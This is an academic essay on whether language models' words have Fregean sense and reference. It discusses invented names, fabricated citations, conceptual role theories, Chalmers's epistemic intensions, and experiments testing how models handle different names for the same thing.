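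The English* case does not show that a language model's words fail to refer. A photocopier would also produce identical copies of a book in English and a same-looking book in English*, yet each copy would still mean what its original meant. An externalist would expect the same of the two models. The best reply available to Hattiangadi and Schoubye is that Carson intended the whole text of *Silent Spring*, whereas nobody intended a new sentence that a model assembles. Lederman and Mahowald's name-replacing program is a fairly convincing answer to this, at least for simple sentences, because "Barack Obama was born in 1564" seems to say something false about Obama even though no author intended it.

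The claim that models lack the necessary attitudes is partly based on a mistake about how they work. A token for "bat" starts with the same vector everywhere, but attention then adjusts it, as with Schüle's "play". Grindrod describes this process as the main advance of transformers over older systems. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, implicit beliefs consist of internal units that correspond to things and vary with their properties, and implicit intentions consist in how such units produce behavior. Researchers would have to investigate whether a model's later vectors meet these conditions, because the starting vectors cannot settle it. Transformers can also process proteins, but this proves little, since brains process sights and smells as well as speech.

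None of this shows that models have intentions. Different vectors for the two kinds of bat would not be enough, as with Orwell's two names. But the argument that models' outputs are meaningless depends on both premises, and the premise about intentions already looks too strong.

### What reference implies for sense

Even if "Eric Blair" in a model's output refers to the man, on Kripke's account we can conclude almost nothing from this about sense. The man in the marketplace refers to Feynman through a chain of earlier speakers, without any way of thinking about him that singles him out. The chains for "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" started on different occasions and lead back to one person, but someone can use both names without knowing anything about how either chain started. A philosopher who thinks that names have no sense can accept everything that Koch says.

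If names do have a sense in English, a public sentence can have a sense whether or not the model grasps it. Green's account is the clearest here, because he says that a model's words carry their ordinary linguistic meaning but declines to say that the machine grasps it. In his example, a Swahili sentence expresses the thought that the dog barks, though a speaker who repeats it need not have that thought. Derivative meaning has the same consequence, since a copy of "Eric Blair wrote 1984" expresses whatever thought the original expressed and the copier adds nothing. Lederman and Mahowald's single-word program is different, because the words it prints could all have their usual meanings while the string as a whole expresses no thought.

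On Evans's theory, as Grindrod applies it, the model has to store information under each name, and what it stores under "George Orwell" may differ from what it stores under "Eric Blair". This could count as a difference in sense. But Evans does not require the information to be true of the referent, so it cannot determine the referent in the way Frege thought a sense did. Millikan's theory is less useful for distinguishing the two names, because both sentences correspond to the same state of affairs.

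If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the public sentence has no sense either, and only the reader supplies one. If an auditor took "bat" in a model's statement to mean the animal and a colleague took it to mean the piece of sports equipment, they would be checking different claims, each of the reader's own making, and neither would have misread the model.

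## Names that a model invents

Language models sometimes cite articles that do not exist. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about Orwell's life in the country by citing a made-up article, Tobias Marsh's "Orwell's Vegetable Garden" (2014), and adds, "'Orwell's Vegetable Garden' describes his potatoes." A reader understands this sentence well enough to look for the article in a library catalog. The sentence appears to have a sense even though the title, used as a name, has no referent. Frege, Russell and Evans disagree about what such a sentence expresses, and therefore about how to mark it.

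### Frege and Russell on the missing article

A model might write "'Orwell's Vegetable Garden' describes his potatoes" when no article has that title. Frege allowed an expression to have a sense without a referent, so on his theory the sentence still expresses a thought. But a sentence's truth value depends on the referents of its parts, so this one has no truth value. Its negation, "'Orwell's Vegetable Garden' does not describe his potatoes", has none either, because the title still has no referent.

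Someone who follows Frege therefore shouldn't mark the sentence false, since that would suggest that its negation is true. She needs a third mark for thoughts that are neither true nor false. She also has to check whether the article exists before asking what it describes.

Under Russell's 1905 analysis of descriptions, the sentence is false. His example was "The present King of France is bald". France has no king, but Russell thought the sentence still claimed that there is exactly one present King of France and that he is bald. The first part is false, so the whole claim is false.

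Russell treated most ordinary names as abbreviated descriptions, so he could treat the title in the same way. Let *A(x)* mean that *x* is an article called "Orwell's Vegetable Garden" that someone named Tobias Marsh published in 2014, and let *P(x)* mean that *x* describes Orwell's potatoes. The sentence then says:

$$\exists x\,\big(A(x) \wedge \forall y\,(A(y) \rightarrow y = x) \wedge P(x)\big)$$

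In words, exactly one such article exists, and it describes Orwell's potatoes. This analysis avoids a problem with Russell's theory of propositions. If the proposition had to contain the article, as the one about Mont Blanc contains the mountain, there would be no proposition, because the article doesn't exist. On this analysis, the proposition contains only properties such as being an article with that title.

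The negation now has two readings. "It is not the case that exactly one such article exists and describes his potatoes" is true. "Exactly one such article exists, and it does not describe his potatoes" is false. An auditor who follows Russell can mark the original sentence false, but she would give the same mark to a sentence about a real article that never mentions potatoes. Someone correcting the text would want to distinguish these errors, because she has to remove an invented reference but only has to remove the claim if the article is real.

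### Evans on senses that depend on an object

Evans accepted senses but denied that an ordinary name can have a sense without a referent. He could not see how a name could have a sense, understood as a way of presenting an object, if there was no object to present. As *Singular Terms and Reference* reconstructs his argument, a sentence does not express a thought if one of its terms lacks a sense. Someone who utters it expresses only an apparent thought, or *Scheingedanke*, a German term that *Evans on Scheingedanke* discusses.

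If the invented title is an ordinary name, an auditor who follows Evans can't mark the sentence true or false. She can't use Frege's third mark either, because the sentence expresses no thought. She should record that the sentence fails to make the claim it seems to make. She can't tell just by reading it whether she has understood a thought, because that depends on whether the article exists.

One objection is that the reader must believe something, or she would not have gone to the library. Evans could reply that other beliefs explain the trip, such as her belief that an article with this title exists. This reply is reasonable, but a reader with a real reference seems to go to the library for the same reason, so it is harder to see what her additional thought about the real article contributes to the explanation.

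Evans thought that Frege shared his view, partly because Frege wrote in 1897 of "mock proper names" and "mock thoughts". He was probably wrong about this, though his view of names could still be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Singular Propositions* disputes his reading. Frege seems to have allowed that a person could truly be said to believe that William Tell shot an apple off his son's head, and if "William Tell" had no sense, there would be no thought for that person to believe. An older edition of the supplement adds that Frege clearly says in the same passage that empty names can have a sense.

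Evans made an exception for names introduced by a description, such as "Julius" for whoever invented the zip fastener. People could understand "Julius was English" even if no single person had invented the zip. A reference to an unfamiliar article is rather like "Julius", because the reader knows the article only as the one with a certain author, title and year. If she takes the title this way, Evans can allow that a sentence about the article expresses a thought. But it is a general thought about whatever fits the description, not the thought about a particular article that the sentence seemed to express.

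Even when an article exists, Evans's standard for thinking about it is demanding. He held that thinking about a particular object requires an "adequate Idea" of it, which is hard to acquire, but that learning to use its name is easy. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, argues that these claims are in tension. If a reader can think about a real article just by learning to use its title, Evans's requirement is too strong.

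### How often models fabricate citations

Real examples look much like the made-up one. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *GhostCite* that a 2025 conference paper cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", supposedly by Alex Brown and James Wilson in the *Journal of Software Engineering* in 2023. They could not find the article in any major database. They also asked 13 models, most of them from 2025, for references in 40 areas of computer science. Between 14% and 95% of the references were invalid, depending on the model.

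*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which models had to supply, without web search, a reference removed from a passage of a biomedical paper. The test used 69 passages and counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched nothing in four bibliographic indexes. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated, and the rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was itself fabricated, which may have made the task unusually hard.

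Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in that study, 10.2%, but it gave no reference in 52.1% of its responses. Of the responses that did give one, 21.3% were fabricated.

Models do better when they can choose what to cite. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, asked GPT-5.5 for 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 papers, again without search. At low reasoning effort, 12.4% of the references had no acceptable match, compared with 6.8% at high effort. They warn that a failed search does not prove that a publication doesn't exist. This applies to all these studies, though Xu and colleagues checked 400 of their invalid references by hand and confirmed that 98% were invalid.

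The lowest rates come from law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested models on questions from Thai court decisions. When they cited statutes from memory, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented only 0.2% of their citations. There are far fewer statutes than research articles, so the same models might still invent research articles more often. Of the 19,815 invented citations counted in the study, 16,209 named a law that does not exist.

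Web search does not seem to stop models from inventing web addresses, at least in older models. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the addresses that ten search-enabled systems cited. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, so most of these probably never existed.

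Invented references also get past human readers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and measured how much the share without a match had risen since before language models came into wide use. They used the increase to estimate that the four collections they studied would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025. This is a projection from data up to August, not a count of identified fakes. Some of the invented titles were attributed to real researchers, so only the author's name had a referent.

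### Wrong details and empty names

A wrong detail is different from an empty name. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three search-enabled models for the bibliographic entries of 931 real papers, and only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. Suppose that Marsh's article existed but came out in 2015. The description with "2014" would then fit nothing, and under Russell's analysis the reference would have the same status as a fabricated one. Most people would say that it refers to Marsh's article and gets the year wrong. Kripke's theory supports them, since people can use a name for something while believing false things about it, as Martha did with Obama.

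A chain of earlier uses does not guarantee a referent. Xu and colleagues could not find a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer hardware that one group of researchers had cited repeatedly, and the cited volume and page numbers did not match the journal's records. They suggest that the citations may point to a paper that is not publicly accessible. If nobody ever wrote it, everyone who copied the citation was using a name that refers to nothing.

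### New names that seem to refer

In other cases a model makes up a name that does seem to refer. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to pick a historical person, invent a new name for them, and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, took part in the Committee of Public Safety, and died during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre.

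In Lederman and Mahowald's second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it, and then describes the picture using those names. The parts did not exist until the model drew them, so no one could have named them in the training data. Lederman and Mahowald assume, but did not test, that models can do such tasks reliably.

Invented names are a problem for the idea that a model's words have only derivative meaning. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, a program can print a new sentence about Obama because people already used "Obama" for him. As far as anyone knows, nobody had used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, so there was no earlier reference to inherit.

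Perhaps the name gets its reference from some person's intentions in another way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people:

- **The people who rate outputs during training.** Their judgments may connect the model's words to the world. But Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could do the tasks well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
- **The model's creators.** A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model only to measure the probability of sentences, it would be odd if only the first model's names referred.
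- **The person who writes the prompt.** The user may intend the new name to stand for whoever fits the description. But a program that prints random words could produce the same prompt by chance, and Lederman and Mahowald judge that the answer would still refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** They find this option the most promising. Its difficulty is that a reader could understand a sentence that the wind had traced in sand equally well, and they think that such a sentence means nothing.

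The arguments about creators and prompts rest on judgments about unusual cases. Someone who thinks all the meaning comes from people may not share those judgments, and could say that the answer to a random prompt refers to no one until somebody reads it.

### Whether the model's attitudes explain the new names

Lederman and Mahowald suggest the simpler explanation that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This would explain the text the model has already produced and predict how it would answer further questions about Starlight.

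Lederman and Mahowald connect this with interpretationism, the view that a thing has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if we can explain its behavior well by treating it as a rational being that has them. A falling apple does not meet this standard, because gravity explains its fall just as simply and predicts more. A person buying coffee does, because an explanation in terms of cells would be far more complicated and not much more accurate. If interpretationism is true, successful uses of new names are evidence that models have such attitudes. Lederman and Mahowald add that these uses should make anyone who gives interpretationism *some* credence somewhat more confident that models have them.

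Someone who denies that models have attitudes can reject interpretationism, as many philosophers do. She can also accept that the model has an internal state that represents Robespierre and connects the new name to stored information about him, without calling that state a belief or an intention. Lederman and Mahowald agree that their examples also support representational states of this weaker kind. Accepting only this weaker kind of state seems the best reply, because it can make the same predictions about further questions while assuming less about the model.

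She could instead deny that the new names mean anything, while accepting that the rest of the text has derivative meaning. But "Marion Starlight died during the Thermidorian Reaction" looks like a meaningful sentence.

Another option is to treat "Marion Starlight" like "Julius", as a name for whoever fits the surrounding description. The words in the description have derivative meaning, so the name could get its referent from them even if the model has no intentions. But much of the description also fits Saint-Just, who served on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined with him. If the text contained a serious mistake about Robespierre, the description might fit nobody, but the name would still seem to refer to him.

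## Sense as the role of a word inside the model

According to conceptual role theories, a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. Someone has the concept of a postage stamp if she connects it in the right way with payment, letters and delivery. Language models learn connections of this kind from text, so if these theories are correct, a model could have something like senses of its own. Piantadosi and Hill made this argument in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists it as one of three kinds of reply to people who doubt that models' words have meaning. In a 2022 survey, about half of researchers working on language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

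### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller's octopus example assumes that reference determines meaning. "Justice" is meaningful but has no obvious referent. Nobody has made an aphid-sized accordion, and nobody could make a perpetual motion machine, but we understand both phrases. San Francisco has no king, yet people can work out that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio.

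Reference does not seem to settle the meaning of ordinary words either. A country could print its postage stamps on clear glass, make them larger than a house, or replace them with electronic tags inside the envelope. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these cases in advance. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that we know a stamp roughly as something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards were introduced, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

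Piantadosi and Hill take a more extreme example from the philosopher Ned Block, the physics equation *f = m · a*. It relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately. Most people who understand it can say very little about what force ultimately is.

A model could learn these relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the Moon. They also cite a result from physics showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a complicated system by recording a single changing quantity. This result shows that a record can contain more information about its source than it seems to, but it doesn't show that text contains enough for a model to learn these relations.

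The evidence about color is more direct. Abdou and colleagues found that a model trained on text had learned important parts of the geometry of color space, such as which colors are close to each other. Patel and Pavlick found that language models needed only a few examples connecting words with colors to match other color words correctly. The models already had many of the right relations between colors and lacked only the link to what people see.

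Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, important for some words and not for others. On their view, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like but may know a lot else about them. They add that we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to tell which meanings it has, because we cannot tell from its architecture or training data. This point also counts against the argument that models lack the intentions that meaning requires, insofar as that argument relies on how engineers train them.

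### What a sense has to do

Having a conceptual role is not the same as having a sense. Schüle connects the two by listing eight properties Frege gave to senses and comparing them with the vectors a model learns. He finds a good match. Frege placed senses between written words and the things in the world, and the vectors are also neither of these. Schüle thinks the only property we might contest is that people grasp a sense through their competence in a language, because we may not want to credit a model with that competence.

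His list leaves out Frege's test of rational doubt, which is the main reason for believing in senses at all. With the test included, a sense has to meet at least these requirements:

1. It presents a referent, so expressions with the same sense have the same referent.
2. It differs between two expressions wherever rational doubt is possible, as with "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair".
3. Different people can grasp it.
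4. It combines with the senses of other words into a thought.
5. An expression can have it without having a referent.

The vectors easily meet the last requirement, though Evans would not impose it on ordinary names. A model computes vectors for the invented title "Orwell's Vegetable Garden" as it does for a real one. But it also computes vectors for random letters, so an expression needs more than a vector to have a sense. The expression's role in the model is a better candidate for its sense, because the invented title has connections with Orwell, gardening and journal articles, while the random letters have almost none.

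Vectors also combine, in a way. "Orwell admired Russell" and "Russell admired Orwell" contain the same words, but a model takes account of their order and computes different vectors for the two sentences. Piantadosi has shown how a system could learn to represent logic, lists and numbers without having them built in, by building internal states that interact as "and", "true" and "false" do. A network could therefore learn such roles, but this doesn't show that a particular language model has.

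Rational doubt is harder for Schüle's view to explain. Orwell's two names have different vectors, but so do "lawyer" and "attorney", and someone who knows both words well could hardly doubt that lawyers are attorneys. If every difference between vectors counted as a difference in sense, no two expressions would have the same sense. A defender of the view needs a rule for which differences matter, and the rule has to depend on what someone could rationally doubt rather than on spelling.

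Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a case where a model seems to follow words rather than concepts. Researchers altered a layer of GPT-J, a 2021 model, so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Edits of this kind depended on the wording, and the model handled "Cheese" and "Fromage" quite separately. Frege would expect a word and its translation to share a sense. But Chalmers treats the result as a limitation of the method, so the model may have had a shared concept of cheese that the edits missed.

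### Context, the whole network and other models

A word's vector changes with the text around it. Schüle thinks this supports his comparison, since Frege wanted a word to have the same sense whenever it occurs in the same context. But Frege also needed senses to stay the same across different sentences. Suppose the reader with the Eton list believes that George Orwell wrote *1984* and that George Orwell fought in Spain. She can immediately conclude that someone who wrote *1984* fought in Spain. If the name had a different sense in each belief, she would first have to work out that both beliefs were about the same man.

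One could reply that the sense is what the vectors for "George Orwell" have in common. For example, the vectors in both sentences may let the model retrieve the same stored information about him. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that the sense is the vector, because it makes the sense part of what the model can do with a whole family of vectors.

If the sense of a word is its role inside the model, it depends on the rest of the network. Schüle accepts this, and says that a vector is only a list of numbers until we consider it together with the other vectors and the process that turns them into text. But if the sense of a word depended on every relation in the network, a little further training would change every sense. Two people would also rarely share a sense, because they rarely connect their concepts in all the same ways. They could then hardly disagree about a thought,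 which is why Frege rejected the view that thoughts are ideas.

Piantadosi and Hill have a partial answer. When people discovered that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, the concept of water gained connections with hydrogen and oxygen, but it had not been meaningless before. Roles can partly overlap, and that is probably enough to explain how people understand each other. But Frege asked whether two people have the *same* thought. To answer that, we have to decide which connections belong to the sense and which are just beliefs about the thing. For example, a model that learns that Orwell kept goats has probably learned something about him without acquiring a new sense for his name.

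Comparing two models raises another problem, because the individual numbers in a vector have no fixed meaning. One model may use 4,000 numbers where another uses 8,000. Even with equal lengths, we could in principle rotate all the vectors in a model and adjust its other numbers so that its outputs stayed exactly the same. Every vector would have changed. The relations between them would not, because for a rotation *Q* and any vectors *u* and *v*,

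$$(Qu) \cdot (Qv) = u \cdot v$$

where the dot product measures how far two vectors point in the same direction, taking their lengths into account. We should therefore compare the pattern of relations in each model. Piantadosi and Hill cite work from 2017 in which Lample and colleagues aligned word vectors from different languages well enough to translate between them, without telling the system which words matched. Schüle likewise expects models with similar training to develop similar representations.

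The alignment result is a good reply to the claim that comparison is impossible. It doesn't show that the models share senses, because two spaces can match well overall and still differ on whether a pair of names stands for one person. Schüle also points out that anyone with access to a model can inspect its vectors, so nothing about them is private. But a sense is public because other people can grasp it too, not just inspect it. For Frege, the image on a patient's retina still belongs to the patient, even though a doctor can inspect it.

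### Twin Earth and narrow content

The most serious problem comes from the requirement that a sense present a referent. Mandelkern and Linzen used Putnam's Twin Earth example to show that a word's history matters, but Putnam's original argument was about what speakers have in their heads. A woman on Earth who knows no chemistry and her exact double on Twin Earth are in the same psychological state when they say "water", but she refers to H<sub>2</sub>O and her double refers to XYZ.

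Putnam thought Frege's tradition assumed both that knowing a word's meaning is a matter of being in a certain psychological state and that meaning determines reference. The doubles show that these assumptions cannot both be true. Putnam gave up the one about psychological states, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* explains. He thought that "water" has an "unnoticed indexical component", meaning that it stands for whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around here. Finding out what that liquid is may take a long investigation.

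Suppose the people of Twin Earth had written the same texts as we have, and their engineers had trained the same model on them in the same way. The two models would contain the same numbers. If their words inherit referents from the training texts, "water" would refer to H<sub>2</sub>O in our model's outputs and to XYZ in theirs. So a vector and its relations to other vectors cannot determine a referent on their own.

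Philosophers often respond by distinguishing two kinds of content. Narrow content depends only on a system's internal states, so doubles always share it, while wide content also depends on the system's surroundings. The role of a word among a model's internal states is a form of narrow content. Many philosophers doubt that narrow content is really content, because it does not seem to be true or false. If both women say "Water is H<sub>2</sub>O", one is right and the other is wrong, although their internal states are the same.

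### Chalmers's intensions

In *The Components of Content*, David Chalmers replies that narrow content has its own truth conditions. He divides a thought's content into two components, one for how the world might actually be and one for how it could have been.

The ordinary notion of an intension covers only how the world could have been. "Hesperus" was an ancient name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star. If Kripke is right about names, both pick out Venus in every possible situation, so they have the same intension. But as *Two-Dimensional Semantics* points out, it still seems that the world could turn out to be one where the names refer to different things. If astronomers announced tomorrow that the evening star had been Mars all along, we would conclude that Hesperus is Mars.

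Chalmers proposes that a word has something close to a Fregean sense, which he calls an epistemic intension. It is a function that maps each way the actual world might be, for all we know a priori, to what the word picks out in that case.

| If the actual world turns out like this | "Hesperus" | "Phosphorus" | "Hesperus is Phosphorus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus is the evening star and the morning star (our world) | Venus | Venus | true |
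| Mars is the evening star and Venus is the morning star | Mars | Venus | false |
| Venus is the evening star and Mars is the morning star | Venus | Mars | false |
| Mars is the evening star and the morning star | Mars | Mars | true |

The columns for the two names differ, so the names have different epistemic intensions even though both pick out Venus in our world. This explains how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can be informative, since someone who learns that it is true can rule out the two middle rows. If we kept our own world fixed and asked what could have happened instead, both names would pick out Venus in every row, even where Mars shines in the evening.

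For a whole sentence *S*, let *D<sub>w</sub>* be a complete description of a way *w* that the world might turn out. Then *S* is true at *w* if and only if we could know

$$D_w \rightarrow S$$

by reasoning alone, without further observation. The description must not contain words such as "Hesperus" or "water", or it could simply state the answer. The speaker does not need a definition of the word. People can usually judge whether someone in a story knows something, for example, although philosophers have not found a satisfactory definition of knowledge.

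Epistemic intensions do well on most of the requirements. The women on the two planets share an epistemic intension for "water", which picks out H<sub>2</sub>O for one and XYZ for the other because their surroundings differ. This weakens Frege's principle, since the sense now determines the referent only together with the speaker's actual surroundings. The intension of a sentence depends on the intensions of its parts. A name without a referent can also have an epistemic intension. "Orwell's Vegetable Garden" picks out nothing in our world, but it would pick out an article if Marsh turned out to have written one.

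Epistemic intensions do less well at capturing rational doubt. "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = the positive cube root of 64" are both true however the world turns out, so they have the same epistemic intension, although Frege's test separates them. Chalmers's definition concerns what someone could know with ideal reasoning, and an ideal reasoner would know that the cube root is 4. Epistemic intensions therefore draw finer distinctions than ordinary intensions but coarser ones than Frege's senses. Two speakers may also associate different epistemic intensions with the same name, but Frege already accepted that people attach different senses to "Aristotle".

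### Whether a model's dispositions fix such a function

We could try to find a model's epistemic intension for "Hesperus" by describing different ways the world might turn out and asking the model what Hesperus is in each. If the model reliably answered "Mars" when the description placed Mars in the evening sky, we could fill in part of the intension. New names would work better, because the training data contain many philosophical discussions of Hesperus, and the model might only be repeating them.

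The answers would probably vary with the wording and with the random choice of tokens. People also make mistakes, so Chalmers asks what a speaker would conclude on ideal reflection, not what she happens to say. We have some idea of what would improve a person's reflection, such as more time, fewer distractions or a check of the arithmetic. With a model, we would have to choose among its first answer, its most frequent answer and the one it gives after a long written calculation, and its dispositions do not determine which of these to count. We could choose the answer that best fits the rest of what it says, but that already treats the model as a rational subject.

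A deeper problem is that such a test only connects descriptions with names, while the table connects ways the world might be with planets. To get from one to the other, we have to assume that "bright", "evening" and "sky" already mean something when the model processes them. If the meanings of these words also consisted only in their relations to other words, the test would never connect anything with a planet. Similarly, *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inferentialism, the view that a word's meaning is its role in inference, requires some interaction with the world.

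Chalmers distinguishes two principles that theories of content use. The first is that what a state represents depends on its use, including its effects on later processing and behavior. The second is that it depends on the information the state carries about what caused it. He counts conceptual role theories as theories of use, and says these work better for abstract concepts such as addition but often leave the content indeterminate. Philosophers increasingly combine the two principles, relying mostly on information to explain what perceptual states represent.

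For a model trained only on text, the inherited reference that Koch and Green defend might supply the missing connection. "Evening" would refer to evenings because its earlier users referred to them, and the model's own dispositions would supply the rest of the function. The function would then not be entirely internal to the model, so it would not be narrow content in the strict sense. Models that also process images have a more direct connection with some things, but Schüle notes that their access to the world is still mediated and they would face the same difficulties as people in finding out what is true.

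A model's dispositions probably determine part of such a function for common words, if we accept that the words inherit some meaning and that there is a standard for which answers count. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the model's vectors alone contain senses.

### A type theory of sense

*A Type Theory of Sense* (Poernomo, 2026) models sense and reference in a type theory, a formal system in which every object belongs to a type. The reference is what a text has already fixed, such as the words before and after a gap, and a sense is a way of filling the gap. Two senses are distinct only relative to a measuring "instrument", such as a program that measures how far apart two texts are, together with a threshold for counting them as separate.

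Poernomo gave GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older OpenAI model, the sentence "We met them near the bank, just before sunset." Two of its four continuations were about a financial bank and two were about a riverbank. At a threshold of 0.40 the continuations were all separate, at 0.60 they formed two groups, one for each meaning, and at 0.70 they joined into one group.

Poernomo proves that a finer version of an instrument never joins what the coarser one separated. A different instrument can, as long as it isn't a finer version of the first. He applies this to Frege's puzzle, where observing the sky separates Hesperus from Phosphorus and astronomical calculation joins them, without contradiction. For Poernomo, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is informative because it has to come from a measurement, whereas "Hesperus is Hesperus" needs none.

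The theorems do not show that Poernomo's instruments measure sense. At the threshold of 0.40, two continuations that both concern a financial bank count as different senses because they tell different stories. How finely senses are separated therefore depends on a threshold that the experimenter chooses, not on what a rational person could doubt. "Bank" also differs from Frege's example because it is one word with two meanings, whereas "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two names for one thing, as Poernomo acknowledges.

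His experiments are small pilots. In the test closest to the theory, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct wrote 200 passages to connect the sentence about the bank with each of three endings. With both methods he used to get the model to fill the gap, an ending about a bank manager steered the passages toward finance, and one about a boat steered them toward the river. With a neutral ending, only one method produced two clusters on a simple score, and the passages did not meet his own standard for two distinct senses. He has not yet run the larger study he proposes.

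The theory's account of names is even less developed. Poernomo assumes a link between the word "Hesperus" and a state of the model, and leaves the explanation of that link to later work. He also ran a pilot on the names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", expecting the model to keep them apart in some respects and connect them when it stated facts, but it did not. The model usually agreed that Hesperus and Phosphorus were the same object, and it always gave the right distance for Venus, but it made up facts about Phosphorus. Poernomo concludes that it accepted the identity without using it to draw inferences. However, "phosphorus" is much more common as the name of a chemical element, so the model may instead have confused the planet's name with the element's.

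## One thing under two names

If a name has something like a sense for a language model, the model's answers should sometimes depend on which of two names for the same thing a question uses. We can therefore apply Frege's test to behavior by asking the same question about a person under two names and comparing the answers. Researchers have done this with thousands of names, mostly to find out how reliably models recall facts. The answers often change with the name, but it is much harder to show that a difference in sense is the reason.

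### The same fact under another name

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) introduces RedirectQA, a set of questions in which only the name of the subject changes. The names come from Wikipedia, where a search for "NYT" redirects to the article "The New York Times". Wikipedia's editors label many of these redirects by kind, such as birth names, pseudonyms, initialisms and misspellings. Some redirects link two different things. For example, the title of a book may lead to the article on its author. Nishida and colleagues therefore selected by hand 33 kinds of redirect that clearly link two names for the same thing.

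They combined the names with facts from the database Wikidata, covering 16 relations such as occupation and place of birth. This gave them 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of names, each made up of an article's title and a redirect to it. To avoid ambiguity, they dropped any redirect that was also the label of something in Wikidata.

Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but gave "actor" for Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms. Using the title of a person's article as the name did not always produce the better answer. The same model correctly gave soccer as the sport of "Pepillo II" but gave baseball for "José García Castro", the title of the article about the same man.

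In a pilot study with Pythia-12B and an older set of questions, 23.7% of 14,489 pairs flipped, meaning that the model was right under one name and wrong under the other. This figure understates the problem because the 6,775 pairs that the model got wrong under both names count as consistent. Of the 7,106 pairs it got right under the article's title, it got 2,821, or about 40%, wrong under the other name.

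In the main study, flips occurred in all 13 models, which ranged from small Pythia models to GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model from 2025. Alternative names and abbreviations, especially initialisms, did the most harm. Long versions of a name did less harm, possibly because they share words with the title. Spelling variants, such as a missing accent or "J M Coetzee" without the periods, did the least, and common errors fell in between. Larger models were often more consistent than smaller ones in the same family. None of the 13 is among the strongest models of 2026, which may well do better.

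If models learned about each name separately, accuracy would depend on how often the name in the question occurred in the training text, and not on how often the same thing appeared under other names. Nishida and colleagues checked this for the ten models with public training data. For Pythia-12B, on questions that used a redirect, accuracy had a correlation of 0.146 with the total frequency of the thing, controlling for the frequency of the particular name, and 0.064 with the frequency of the name, controlling for the total. Both correlations are small, but they suggest that some of what a model learns about Guetta under one name is available under the other.

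They also asked Pythia-12B direct questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It answered yes for 33.4% of the true pairs and no for 71.1% of the false ones, an average accuracy of 52.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The model may have lacked the information that the names co-refer, but a tendency to answer "no" would produce similar results. Initialisms caused many more flips than long names but scored about the same on these questions, so whatever the questions measured does not explain the difference in flips.

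### Mentions of one thing inside a model

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, looked for a connection between different names for the same thing in the activations of five models, the newest from 2024. They used about 160,000 sentences in which each mention was labeled with the person, place or organization it stands for, and recorded the vector at the mention's last token. A model processes text from left to right, so the vector at that point can't reflect the rest of the sentence. They therefore entered each sentence twice and took the vector from the second copy.

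They then measured whether mentions of the same thing lay close together and apart from mentions of other things, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When one name stood for several things, as "Georgia" stands for a country and a U.S. state, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9. When one thing had several names, they scored between 0.66 and 0.8. In Llama-2 7B, the score for varied names rose from 0.3 at the start of the network to 0.81 at layer 8, so the model was using context to bring the names together. It did worse with names that share almost no letters, scoring 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

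These scores may overstate how well the models group mentions by identity. Before measuring, Sakata and colleagues reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the directions that best separate the groups. The clusters therefore show that the vectors contain information about identity, but not that the model itself groups the mentions this way. The comparison with simpler word vectors is more convincing, because those vectors went through the same procedure and scored much lower.

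Sakata and colleagues also tested whether Llama-2 7B's answers changed with the name. They completed prompts such as "[X] was founded in" with different names for the same organization, and calculated how often the model gave its most common answer. The average was 71% for 20 organizations with similar names and 39% for 20 with very different names. This example prompt is poor, though, because both a year and a city can complete it correctly. A model that answered "1865" for one name and "London" for another would count as inconsistent even if both answers were true.

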